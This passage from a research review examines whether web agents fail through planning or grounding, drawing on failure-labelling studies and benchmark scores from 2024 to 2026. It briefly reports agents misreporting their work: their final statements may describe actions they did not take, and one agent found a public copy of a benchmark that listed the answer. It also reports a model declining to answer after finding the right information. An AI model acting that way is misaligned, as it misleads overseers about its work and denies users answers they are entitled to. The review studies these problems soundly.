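$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the operation or typed value is wrong} \\ \sum_j w_j h_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

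where $h_j$ is 1 if grounder $j$ hits the target and 0 if it misses. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and give more influence to grounders that are confident in their answers. The grounder then trains on descriptions that led to the right element, which gives the planner a better partner in the next round.

A single model that did both jobs got 50.1% of steps right on Mind2Web. The separate planner and grounder got 53.5% after the first round and 58.4% after the third. Splitting the jobs may not fully explain the initial 3.4-point gain, since the pair had twice as many parameters and apparently also received reward training that the single model didn't. The later gains depended on the rewards as well as new training data, since the models improved less without the rewards.

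Using several grounders to evaluate the plans also helped. With only the team's own grounder, the final score was 56.5%, about two points lower. A description that works for several grounders is probably clearer than one that works for a single grounder, so this method may reduce the risk of a planner learning wording that works only with the grounder it was trained with.

Prune4Web's results seem to suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues trained one version with separate models for planning, filtering and grounding, and another with a single model for all three. On new tasks from familiar websites, the single model got 52.4% of steps right and the separate models got 42.2%. Most of that gap existed before the team trained the planners with rewards.

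Whether the parts share a model therefore doesn't determine how well they work together. The two studies agree more closely on how to train a planner. In both, the planner improved when its training depended on what happened after it wrote a plan. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the planner when the filter kept the right element and the grounder selected it, which raised the score by 4.3 points for the separate models and 5.9 for the single model.

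All of these scores come from saved Mind2Web pages, so some of the gains may reflect the annotators' habits. Neither study shows how much the joint training would help on live websites.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why it can be hard to attribute an improvement to the planner or the grounder. After the first round of training, the planner combined several targets in one description and gave the wrong value to enter. After the second, it chose the right field and value but called the field the "miles input field", and the grounder missed it. After the third, it used the label on the page, "MILES FROM LOCATION", and the grounder found it. The planner chose the same action in the second and third rounds, but its wording became more precise and the grounder also received more training, so either change could have produced the correct click.

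## What do records of failed runs blame?

Swapping or retraining part of an agent shows what that change does, but every comparison needs a new set of runs. Researchers can also search runs that have already failed for the mistake behind each one. The records usually contain the agent's actions and the pages it saw, and sometimes its reasoning. Four recent studies of this kind point mainly to planning, and two point to grounding. Much of the disagreement comes from the categories the researchers chose.

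### How do researchers label a failed run?

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe the procedure in detail. The team, at Google DeepMind, tested agents on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash analyze the failed runs in three steps:

1. The benchmark's own check decides whether the run failed, so the model doesn't have to judge this.
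2. The model assigns one of four categories in a fixed order of priority. The agent may have stopped with a wrong answer, got stuck repeating itself, failed to make a reasonable attempt, or failed in some other way.
3. The model compares the run with successful ones and picks the first step where the agent's choice clearly departed from them.

Looking for the first departure keeps the model from attributing a failure to a mistake that happened only because of an earlier one. If an agent opens the wrong hotel's page and then copies down the wrong price, the failure began with opening the wrong page. But the first departure may not be a mistake, because other routes can also work, or it may be a small mistake that the agent could have corrected if a later step had gone better.

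The researchers compared the model's categories with human labels for 40 failed runs, ten from each category, and 37 matched. This shows that the model can apply the rules, but not that the categories identify why runs failed. "Stuck", for example, mostly describes how a run ended. They treat loops as a sign of poor planning, but an agent can also get stuck because its clicks keep missing or because the scaffold can't operate a menu, as seems to have happened on the Six Flags website.

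People find causes hard to agree on too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, had two experts label 40 failed runs independently. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the labellers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The experts scored 0.61, which means they agreed on about 69% of cases if chance alone would produce 20% agreement.

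A language-model judge scored 0.84 against one human annotator, or about 87% agreement on the same assumption. The judge matched that person better than the two experts matched each other. It labels consistently, but it may be reproducing one person's view of what counts as, for example, a planning error.

### Which records point to planning?

Xue and colleagues sorted the errors of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, by hand. Operator had completed 61% of the 300 tasks on Online-Mind2Web, the best result among the six agents they tested in early 2025. Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of its errors, and navigation errors for 19.6%. The rest were skipped steps (such as filling in a form without submitting it), misunderstandings of the whole task, and a few rarer problems. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 97 errors.

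Operator often got numbers and times wrong. For a task about used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, it set the range to 2001 to 2012. It also sometimes missed an unusual website feature that the task required, although it explored more than the other agents.

The other agents tended to ignore requirements, give up early or repeat themselves. They also relied heavily on keyword searches. Asked to find the cheapest 27- to 32-inch Samsung or LG monitor with a 4K IPS display, three of them typed a single loose query instead of using the shop's filters.

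Most of this is planning in the broad sense Shlomov and colleagues use, but some filter errors could have another cause. On the flight-tracking site FlightAware, Operator had to find flights arriving between 8 and 11 p.m. and failed to set the time slider correctly. It may have chosen the wrong times, or chosen the right times but been unable to drag the handle to them. Either would count as a filter error.

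The benchmark's strictness may also make filter errors more common. Under the instructions for WebJudge, its automatic judge, a filter must match the requested range exactly, and typing every requirement into a search box isn't enough. People judged the runs in this analysis, but if they applied similar standards, a user might have accepted some of the Operator runs counted as filter errors.

Records from longer tasks also seem to point to planning. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks that require information from at least two pages. One task is to find the combined price of two pairs of football cleats and identify the pair with the better customer rating. People completed 85% of the tasks. Browser Use and AgentOccam, two agents running on GPT-4o, often completed less than 20–30% of a website's tasks.

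The researchers examined 100 randomly chosen failed tasks but did not say who labeled the failures. In 90 of them, the agent never reached all the pages it needed. In 40, it stopped too early, and in 40 it relied too much on the site's search box. These categories overlap, and at least 30 failures must have involved both a missing page and an early stop.

Stopping early is only one reason an agent might miss a page, so the 90% figure could have several causes. Huang and colleagues also mention agents getting trapped in loops and clicking irrelevant links that looked similar to the right one. In some of the other studies, clicking a look-alike link would count as a grounding error. The figure is also high partly by design, because an agent can hardly answer a two-page question after visiting one page. Since the benchmark leaves out forms and checkouts, agents have few chances to fail on controls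 that are hard to operate.

In the DeepMind study, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48% of all its runs, which is about 64% of its failures. Another 13% of the failures ended with a wrong answer.

Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks step by step and had a language-model judge label the failures. The judge could give a run more than one of the seven labels because, for example, forgetting an instruction might cause a planning error. They concluded that planning and memory problems dominate as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone probably won't solve them.

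Four of their seven categories describe problems that arise during a run, and together they make up 72.5% of the labels. That share includes misunderstood instructions, changes in the environment and the build-up of earlier mistakes as well as planning. The researchers also lengthened the web tasks mainly by joining several separate tasks together. An agent with more goals to track will have more trouble with planning and memory, even if each goal is easy.

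None of these four studies has a category for clicking on the wrong element. A labeller who saw such a click had to record its consequence, such as a wrong filter, a loop or an unvisited page. The studies therefore can't show that grounding errors are rare. UGround's error analysis did have a grounding category, and only about 9% of the Mind2Web failures fell into it, so the general conclusion may still be right for agents with a good grounder.

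### Which records point to grounding?

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the highest share of errors to grounding. The team gave 22 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on tasks for web agents, robots, games and other uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 34.5% of the 200 web questions correctly, and the team classified 78% of the model's analyzed web errors as grounding errors.

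These were single questions about a screenshot, so the model never had to carry out a task. Many of the screenshots came from phones and professional desktop software, so "web" describes them only loosely. The questions came from four existing datasets, two of which ask only for the coordinates of a described element, so nearly every mistake on those questions has to be a grounding error. Some of the wrong options were also hard to rule out because they were only a few pixels from the target.

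The other two datasets ask for the next action on a phone. If the team sampled errors evenly from all four datasets, grounding accounted for at least 56% of the errors on the next-action questions, even if every error on the coordinate questions was a grounding error. So the choice of datasets can't explain the whole result.

However, the definition of a grounding error is broad, covering any case in which the model "understands the goal" but fails to locate the corresponding element. Many next-action options are positions to tap, so choosing the wrong action can also fit this definition. For example, a model that correctly identifies the goal of deleting an account, but taps the settings icon when it should open the profile page, has made a grounding error by this definition, though Shlomov and colleagues would call it a planning error.

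Gemini 3.1 Pro also labelled its own errors, using the reasoning it had written with each answer. That reasoning may not show why it chose that answer. People reviewed 100 of the labels, but these covered all five subject areas, so perhaps only about 20 concerned the web.

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) use "grounding" in a different sense in *EgoUseBench*. They tested agents that help people wearing a camera, for instance by adding the tortillas in front of the wearer to an online shopping cart. The agents worked on simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps, and also did each task in a text-only setting, where written instructions replaced the video.

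A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, labelled 604 failed runs by four other models, and a person decided the unclear cases. In the text-only setting, 90.2% of failures were "linking" errors, which the researchers place under "context grounding". In a linking error, the agent doesn't match the user's description to a suitable item on the site. An agent that puts the wrong brand of tortillas in the cart has made a linking error, even if it clicked where it intended.

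The agents chose page elements by ID from the accessibility tree, so they never had to work out screen coordinates. Deciding which product satisfies a request is part of choosing the next action, so in Shlomov and colleagues' terms, nearly all of the 90.2% would be planning errors. The result is evidence that current models have trouble recognizing the right item rather than clicking on it.

The two strongest sources of evidence for blaming grounding are therefore weaker than they look. *AgentVQA* does show that agents still struggle to locate elements when they have to work from pixels and the alternatives are close together. *EgoUseBench* mainly adds to the evidence about planning.

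### How would different studies label the same run?

One of the DeepMind team's failed runs shows how much the categories matter. The agent had to find where in Pennsylvania a production called "The Chair" was filmed. It was expected to find the right Wikipedia page, identify the college where filming took place, and search for that college on a map. On its third step, the agent clicked a link to "The Chair (2007 film)", although the task was about a television show. It then followed irrelevant information until it failed.

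The table applies the definitions of six studies to that click.

| Study | Label |
|---|---|
| Wang, Gooding and colleagues | Stuck or wrong answer, depending on how the run ended |
| Xue and colleagues | Navigation error |
| Huang and colleagues | Failure to reach a required page |
| Gupta and colleagues | Grounding error if the agent wanted the show's page, misunderstanding of the goal if it wanted the film's |
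| Chen and colleagues | Linking, a form of context grounding |
| Shlomov and colleagues | Planning error |

The same mistake could count as a planning failure in one study and a grounding failure in another. The labels also suggest different remedies. If the agent wanted the show's page and confused two similar links, a clearer list of links might have helped. If it didn't realize that several productions share the title, it needed to check the page before going on.

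A labeller can tell these cases apart only by reading the agent's reasoning, as the rule in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* requires. Operator doesn't reveal its intermediate reasoning, so a labeller who sees a click on the wrong link in its record has to guess why.

### Which failures are neither planning nor grounding?

Some runs fail because a website obstructs the agent. *BrowserArena* (2025) collected tasks from users and had people mark the steps where agents went wrong on live websites. Three problems recurred: captchas, pop-up banners and attempts to go straight to a web address, which the agent had sometimes invented.

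When an agent invents a URL, the error is partly one of planning, since the agent could have used the site's menus, and partly a lack of knowledge about the site. Captchas are a different kind of obstacle because they are designed to keep software out. Even if an agent recognizes the captcha, plans to get past it and finds the right box, the site may still block it.

Pop-ups can cause errors that seem to have other causes. In one example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, a page loaded slowly and a banner briefly appeared. The agent proceeded as if it had reached one person's profile while the browser was still showing another's, so its next actions applied to the wrong account. Someone who looked only at those actions might conclude that the agent had mixed up the two users. Xue and colleagues found that failed runs by Operator and two other agents took nearly twice as many steps as successful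 ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups.

Website obstacles such as bot protection and pop-ups rarely dominate published failure counts, partly because researchers remove them in advance. Xue and colleagues left out websites with strong protection against bots. Huang and colleagues used fixed rules to handle pop-ups and cookie notices, and avoided pages that require a login. Chen and colleagues used simulated websites. These choices are sensible for comparing models, but the reported shares of failures therefore come from websites that are unusually easy for agents to use.

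Memory failures are another cause that doesn't fit neatly under planning or grounding. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* reports them in agents that operate screens, and Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish two ways they happen. In one example, an agent applied a filter for new products but later added a renewed one to the cart. The requirement was still in the text the model received, but the model had stopped following it. In another, an agent was scrolling through a list of contributors to a software project when the history became too long for the model, so the scaffold dropped the earlier pages, which contained numbers the agent needed to compare.

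A model that can read more text at once might have kept the contributors' numbers, but it might still have chosen the renewed product. An agent that regularly checked its cart against the original request might have caught that mistake.

A small experiment by Gupta and colleagues also shows that memory matters. When they removed the list of previous actions from questions about the next action on a phone, average accuracy across five models fell by about 10 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a failure label because the researchers changed one input and measured the effect.

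### Would fixing the most common failure rescue the most tasks?

A failed run can contain several mistakes, but many labelling methods record only one. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 20. Of the other 80 runs, 30 contain only a planning error, 20 contain only a grounding error and 30 contain both. If the planning error comes first in half of the runs that contain both, the counts look like this:

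| | Planning | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that contain this error | 60 | 50 |
| Failures labelled with it because it came first | 45 | 35 |
| Tasks rescued by removing only this error | 30 | 20 |

A report that classified each failure by its first error would attribute 56% of the failures to planning and 44% to grounding. But perfect planning alone would rescue only 38% of them, and perfect grounding alone would rescue 25%. The remaining 30 tasks need both improvements, because fixing the first error would still leave the other.

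An effective fix also rarely removes every error it targets. After finding that agents often got stuck, the DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of subgoals. At each step, the agent checked which subgoals it had completed and what it still had to do. The table shows how its runs ended, as percentages of all runs.

| Outcome | Without subgoals | With subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 48.4 | 39.9 |
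| Stopped with a wrong answer | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| No reasonable attempt | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Other failure | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Completed (the remainder) | 24.6 | 32.3 |

Getting stuck was by far the most common failure, but adding subgoals, a method meant to prevent it, removed less than a fifth of the stuck runs. Some of the runs that no longer got stuck probably ended with a wrong answer instead. The percentages are consistent with 126 runs without subgoals and 158 with them, so the two groups probably don't cover the same tasks, and the comparison is approximate. On the full benchmark, Wang, Gooding and colleagues report that success rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, a gain of about 15 tasks.

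The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained Gemma 3, a smaller open model, with rewards for reaching subgoals. About 21% of its runs got stuck, compared with 33% for a version trained only to imitate demonstrations. But about 31% of its runs now ended with a wrong answer. The researchers think that training taught agents to stop even when they weren't sure, since successful endings brought a large reward. They consider this better than getting stuck, but users might disagree, because a confident wrong answer is harder to notice than an agent going in circles.

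A problem's share of failures can fall even as the number of failures it causes rises. In *EgoUseBench*, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B together failed 96 of their 400 runs with written instructions, so they made at most 96 linking failures. With live video, they failed 240 runs, and linking accounted for half of the failures that Chen and colleagues labelled. If the labelled failures were typical, that is about 120 linking failures. Linking's share was still much lower than the 90.2% across all four models with written instructions, because other problems grew faster.

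The most common failure also depends on the model. With video, GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash most often misjudged what the user wanted, especially after a request changed, while Kimi and Qwen most often failed at linking. A developer who used one model's failures to decide how to improve another could work on the wrong problem.

Records of failed runs leave out mistakes that agents correct. In one successful run, Operator intended to select black for a men's blazer on the Uniqlo website but clicked blue, then noticed the mistake and fixed it. Because the run succeeded, this grounding error doesn't appear in any count of failures. Better grounding would have saved a step without increasing the success rate. If agents notice a wrong color more easily than a wrong assumption about the task, failure records will undercount grounding errors.

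Judging whether a habit is harmful also requires looking at successful runs. Huang and colleagues found heavy use of search boxes in 40% of failures, but that figure means little without the rate in successful runs. If that rate was also 40%, discouraging searches might not help. This is why the DeepMind team's comparison with successful runs is useful.

Finally, a label may not identify the part of the agent that needs to improve. Most of Gemini's errors on the *AgentVQA* web questions counted as grounding errors. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16% without extended reasoning and 47% with it. Gupta and colleagues didn't label GPT-5.6 Sol's errors, so its weaknesses may differ from Gemini's. Still, a model may be able to avoid some apparent errors of perception by reasoning longer about what it sees.

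## Have stronger models closed the gap?

In 2024, Shlomov and colleagues predicted that a smarter model would do little for web agents on real websites. Early results seemed to support them. In April 2025, Xue and colleagues reported that many newer agents did no better on Online-Mind2Web than SeeAct, an agent more than a year old, though OpenAI's Operator did better. A year later, the best agents completed over 90% of the benchmark's tasks.

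### Scores since 2024

Most of the Online-Mind2Web scores below come from two lists, *Online-Mind2Web* and *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, kept by Steel, a company that provides browsers for AI agents. The June 2026 scores come from R&D World (2026), which collected them from the developers' own documents.

| Benchmark | Date | Agent or model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Early 2025 | SeeAct with GPT-4o | 30.7% |
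| Online-Mind2Web | Early 2025 | Operator | 61% |
| Online-Mind2Web | July 2025 | ACT-1 | 45.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web | By May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 93.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | By May 2026 | Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% |
| WebArena | 2023 | GPT-4 | 14% |
| WebArena | May 2025 | AgentOccam with GPT-4o | 45.7% |
| OSWorld | 2024 | Best model in the original paper | 12% |
| OSWorld | February 2026 | Claude Sonnet | 72.5% |
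| OSWorld-Verified | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |

In the papers that introduced WebArena and OSWorld, people completed about 78% of the WebArena tasks and 72% of the OSWorld tasks. The best models have now passed the human score on OSWorld. Anthropic's Sonnet models rose from under 15% to 72.5%, according to CalcSnippets' *Claude's Computer Use Jump to 72.5 Percent on OSWorld*.

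Part of the rise in OSWorld scores may come from repairs to the test. According to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*, a July 2025 rebuild called OSWorld-Verified fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks. A model may now pass a task that no agent could have passed before. The human score comes from the original tasks, so people might also do better on the repaired ones.

On Online-Mind2Web, early progress was mostly on longer tasks. ACT-1 completed 65.1% of the easy tasks, up from 60.2% for SeeAct with GPT-4o, and 23.0% of the hard ones, up from 8.1%. This fits the earlier arithmetic for an agent that makes fewer mistakes per step.

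These scores don't isolate the effect of better models, because the scaffolds changed too. Browser Use Cloud, for example, is a complete commercial product. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOccam as the best open-source agent on WebArena as of May 2025. AgentOccam used GPT-4o, a model from the same generation as GPT-4, and tripled GPT-4's original score, so much of that gain probably came from the scaffold.

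### Changing the model but not the scaffold

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on nine benchmarks under controlled conditions, which makes it possible to examine models and scaffolds separately. For Online-Mind2Web, they used two scaffolds: SeeAct and Browser-Use, an open-source browser automation tool.

HAL's *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* pages list seven models that ran in both scaffolds, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of the 300 tasks each completed.

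| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| o3 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 31.7 | 18.3 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high effort | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in SeeAct let the agent complete 36 more tasks, a gain of 12 percentage points, but the same change in Browser-Use lowered the score by 4 points. So in 2025 a stronger model could help a good deal, but only in some scaffolds.

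Kapoor and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's models do better in SeeAct and Claude models do better in Browser-Use, but GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 6 points higher in Browser-Use. The models that did better in SeeAct were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The scores don't explain the difference. On average, switching between the two scaffolds changed a model's score by 8 points.

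Giving a model more reasoning effort made almost no difference. The six changes in the table range from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2 points, with an average gain of 0.7. Most HAL scores come from a single run, so chance could account for all the changes. The high setting allowed the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Across all of HAL's benchmarks, more effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

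The two best agents on Online-Mind2Web were GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use. They differed by only seven tasks, but Kapoor and colleagues reported that the GPT-5 run cost \$171 and the Claude run cost \$1,577, about nine times as much. That ratio is now in doubt because, according to a notice on HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page in October 2026, the software had counted some model responses twice, which doubled the reported costs of some runs but not others. If the error affected only one of these two runs, the true ratio would be about 5 or about 18.

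The scaffold can also hide a model's abilities. AssistantBench, another HAL benchmark, asks agents to find information on the web. Signs of a technical problem such as a browser crash, which a smarter model might not have prevented, appeared in 56% of failed runs but only 2% of successful ones. AssistantBench's instruction not to guess also caused trouble, because Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information. It scored 7.3%, while the older and cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16.7%.

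HAL has stopped adding new models, but other teams have since compared models using a single scaffold. In Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks on live websites, and GPT-5.5 came second with 68%. Both used the open-source Browser-Use library. With 100 tasks, the true gap could be from about zero to 24 points. Fable 5 cost about \$5.80 per task.

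### How models learned to click for themselves

GPT-4o needed a separate grounder in the 2025 swapping experiments because it had learned to describe images but not to give accurate positions in them.

A native agent includes the position in the action it writes, such as a click 412 pixels from the left of the screen and 305 from the top. Developers can teach this with screenshots that pair a described element with its coordinates, as was done for UGround, and with recordings of whole tasks. When Anthropic released its first Claude model for operating computers in October 2024, it said that training the model to count pixels accurately had been critical. After this training, developers can reward the model for completing whole tasks. This trains planning and grounding together, because either a bad choice or a missed click can prevent the model from earning the reward.

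Unlike divided agents, native agents also don't have to describe their target to a second model, so vague descriptions can no longer cause errors. But without a description, it is harder for researchers to identify the intended target when the model clicks on the wrong thing.

Grounding has improved quickly on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of tiny targets in professional software. Microsoft's Phi-Ground model scored 38% with the benchmark's own instructions in 2025. In the 2026 comparison by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% and the best specialized grounder scored 71.1%. General models have since overtaken that grounder. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, lists scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, all without extra tools.

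The same page also includes results for OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld that gives partial credit, so this improvement can be compared with progress on whole tasks.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction in errors or lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 76.9% | 92.7% | 68% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |

GPT-6 Astra missed about two-thirds fewer targets than GPT-5.6 Sol, but lost only a fifth fewer points on whole tasks. If missed clicks had caused most of the lost points, the points lost should have fallen by much more than a fifth. GPT-6 Astra was also better at reasoning and at remembering long texts, so better grounding may explain only part of the improvement on whole tasks.

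This is one of the clearest signs that grounding is no longer the main limit for the strongest models, but it isn't conclusive. In the comparison by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, ScreenSpot-Pro scores poorly predicted success on whole tasks. A model could click small icons very accurately but still have trouble dragging a slider. Computer use has improved further since then, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists it among the advances in the models released in November 2026.

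### Did the gap move to harder tasks?

An agent can do well on one web benchmark and badly on another. Hsu and colleagues report that Browser-Use with GPT-4o completed 81.1% of the tasks in WebVoyager, an older benchmark on live websites, but only 13.2% of the tasks in WebDS. AgentOccam, which had led on WebArena, completed 4.8% of the WebDS tasks, while people completed about 90%.

WebDS contains 870 data-science tasks on 29 websites. In one, the agent has to find a university's undergraduate enrollment by racial and ethnic group, compare it with national trends, and write a report for the university's planning committee. Hsu and colleagues attribute the failures partly to repetition, shortcuts, and "poor information grounding." They use this term for conflicts between the model's memory and the page's content, not for trouble finding buttons.

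GPT-4o did about as well on WebDS as the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and the open model Qwen2.5-72B. This agrees with the prediction by Shlomov and colleagues, but all three models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show what a much stronger model could do. WebDS also doesn't show that the gap changed over time. The same agent with the same model did well on one test and badly on the other, so the harder tasks had always been too hard for it.

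Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Odysseys*, which tests stronger models on long tasks. They asked 248 people in the United States and Britain to label parts of their own browsing history, and combined related parts into longer tasks. Other tasks came from the researchers or a language model. The benchmark has 200 tasks on live websites. An easy one is to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether a certain cooking pot comes in light green, and find a video about installing part of a dishwasher. A hard one is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with game dates, transport, places to stay and local food.

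Each task has about six requirements, and a language-model judge checks them one by one. All the models ran in the same software with a limit of 100 steps, and each used its own recommended settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model met every requirement.

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 |
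| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.5 | 22.2 | 19.6 | 1.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Results differed greatly between models, even though the software was the same. GPT-5.4 completed more than three times as many tasks as its smaller version. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had been accurate enough in 2025 to serve as the grounder for GPT-4o, but it completed only two of the 200 tasks, so being able to find elements evidently wasn't enough.

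Some of the drop on longer tasks comes from errors adding up. GPT-5.4 completed 93% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web. If a longer task consisted of $k$ such tasks and the agent had to complete them all, its chance of success would be

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.93^k$$

An easy Odysseys task would then be as difficult as three short tasks in a row, which fits the example with the recipe, the pot and the video. A medium task would equal about seven, and medium tasks typically have six to eight planned steps. But a hard task would equal about 45, and few hard tasks are that long. The match for easy and medium tasks may be partly luck, since the two benchmarks use different websites and judges. Even so, the difficulty of hard tasks seems to come from more than the additional chances to make ordinary mistakes.

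The failed runs suggest what that might be. Claude Opus 4.6 met no requirements in 12 runs, and in 6 of them it kept gathering information and never produced the document the user had asked for. GPT-5.4 scored zero in 7 runs, and in 4 of them it wrote a long, correct plan, then stopped after a few steps or without touching the browser. On tasks such as the stadium trip, both models got stuck in the first phase, for example collecting game schedules, and never reached the flights or hotels.

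In these cases, the models failed to judge when to move from one part of the task to the next, which some studies count as execution and others as planning. These are not grounding failures, and they don't look like bad high-level planning either, since GPT-5.4 had listed the right pages to visit. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that agents failed mainly because they went in circles or lost track of their objectives, not because they ran out of context window.

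The 100-step limit also lowered some scores. Opus 4.6 reached it on 39% of the tasks, and each of those attempts took about half an hour and cost about \$2.50. With 200 steps, Opus 4.6 completed many more tasks, but Qwen 3.5, an open model, did not.

Jang and colleagues also saw the strongest models avoid some grounding. One task was to list ten knee surgeons in a spreadsheet, with five pieces of information about each. GPT-5.4 wrote the whole table in code and pasted it in one action instead of finding and filling 50 cells separately. When a shop's page didn't display properly, GPT-5.4 sometimes opened its source code and searched for sizes and stock levels. Better planning can therefore reduce the number of clicks that have to be accurate, which makes it even harder to separate gains in planning from gains in grounding.

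On harder tests, agents often complete most of a task without finishing it. On Odysseys, Opus 4.6 met 69% of the requirements but met every requirement in only 44.5% of tasks. OSWorld 2.0 shows a similar difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the leading score in September 2026, 41.7%, on AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, which requires every checkpoint to pass. These scores come from different models and possibly different versions of the grading, so the exact gap is uncertain.

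### Could the judge or the training data explain the scores?

The Online-Mind2Web scores depend on who judges the runs. OSU NLP Group reports that the agent success rates measured by WebJudge differ from those measured by human judges by only 3.8 points on average, because many of WebJudge's mistakes cancel out. An error of that size couldn't explain a rise from about 31% to 93%.

WebJudge's errors matter when comparing the highest-scoring agents. If it wrongly rejected one success in seven, even a perfect agent would score only 86%. So if an agent scores 97%, the judge must rarely reject successful runs, and it may also accept some failed ones. A difference of a few points between two agents at this level is weak evidence that one is better.

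Submissions can also differ in ways that make the test easier. The benchmark's maintainers ask developers to start their agents on the specified website, because an agent that starts from Google may complete the task on an easier site. They also ask developers to leave the agent's final statement out of the record, because it may describe actions the agent didn't take, and the judge may accept it as true.

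Judging whether an agent succeeded gets harder as runs get longer. Jang and colleagues had people check 120 runs by Opus 4.6 and compared their judgments with those of two automatic methods. The Online-Mind2Web judge, which gives a single verdict on the whole run, agreed with people 75% of the time and missed 30% of the successes. The other method, which checks each requirement separately, agreed with them 93% of the time. On long tasks, the Online-Mind2Web judge would have understated this agent's performance.

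Another concern is that models may have trained on the benchmark tasks. The maintainers of Online-Mind2Web ask developers not to train on its tasks, but those tasks and the earlier Mind2Web recordings are public. Agents can also find answers while they work. Kapoor and colleagues counted eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent came across the correct answer in a dataset or paper online. One agent, looking for the nearest place to eat at 11 p.m. by a park in Connecticut, found a public copy of the benchmark that listed the answer, McDonald's.

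The tasks in Odysseys were new when the models attempted them, so Opus 4.6 can't have completed 44 of the 45 easy ones simply by memorizing old benchmark tasks. It may have practiced on many of the same popular websites. That practice would help ordinary users too, but it would be less useful on a site that few people visit or inside a company's own software.

### Was the prediction wrong?

Stronger models have closed the gap on everyday tasks on public websites, where agents went from completing about a third of tasks to more than nine in ten. Better scaffolds account for some of this improvement, and the HAL results show that they can matter as much as the model. But on the easy tasks in Odysseys, GPT-5.4 completed 80% and GPT-5.4 mini completed 22% in the same software, a difference so large that it must come mainly from the models.

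The reasoning behind the prediction may have been partly right, however. The models of 2026 reason better than GPT-4o, but their developers have also trained them to use computers, which may have supplied some of the practical knowledge that Shlomov and colleagues thought agents lacked. No published comparison separates the effect of better reasoning from the effect of this training, because nobody has tested a model with the reasoning ability of GPT-5.4 and no training in operating a browser.

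The prediction has held up better in specialized work, where Shlomov and colleagues expected knowledge to matter most. Steel lists a healthcare benchmark built by a Stanford laboratory with Stanford Healthcare. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 51.9% on it in the Browser-Use scaffold, and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 47.4%. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning a contract-software firm's workflows into training tasks, so that OpenAI's models can learn a company's business rules and check their own work against the original request. OpenAI would have less reason to do this if a smarter model could work out those rules by itself.

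## Does more computation during the task help?

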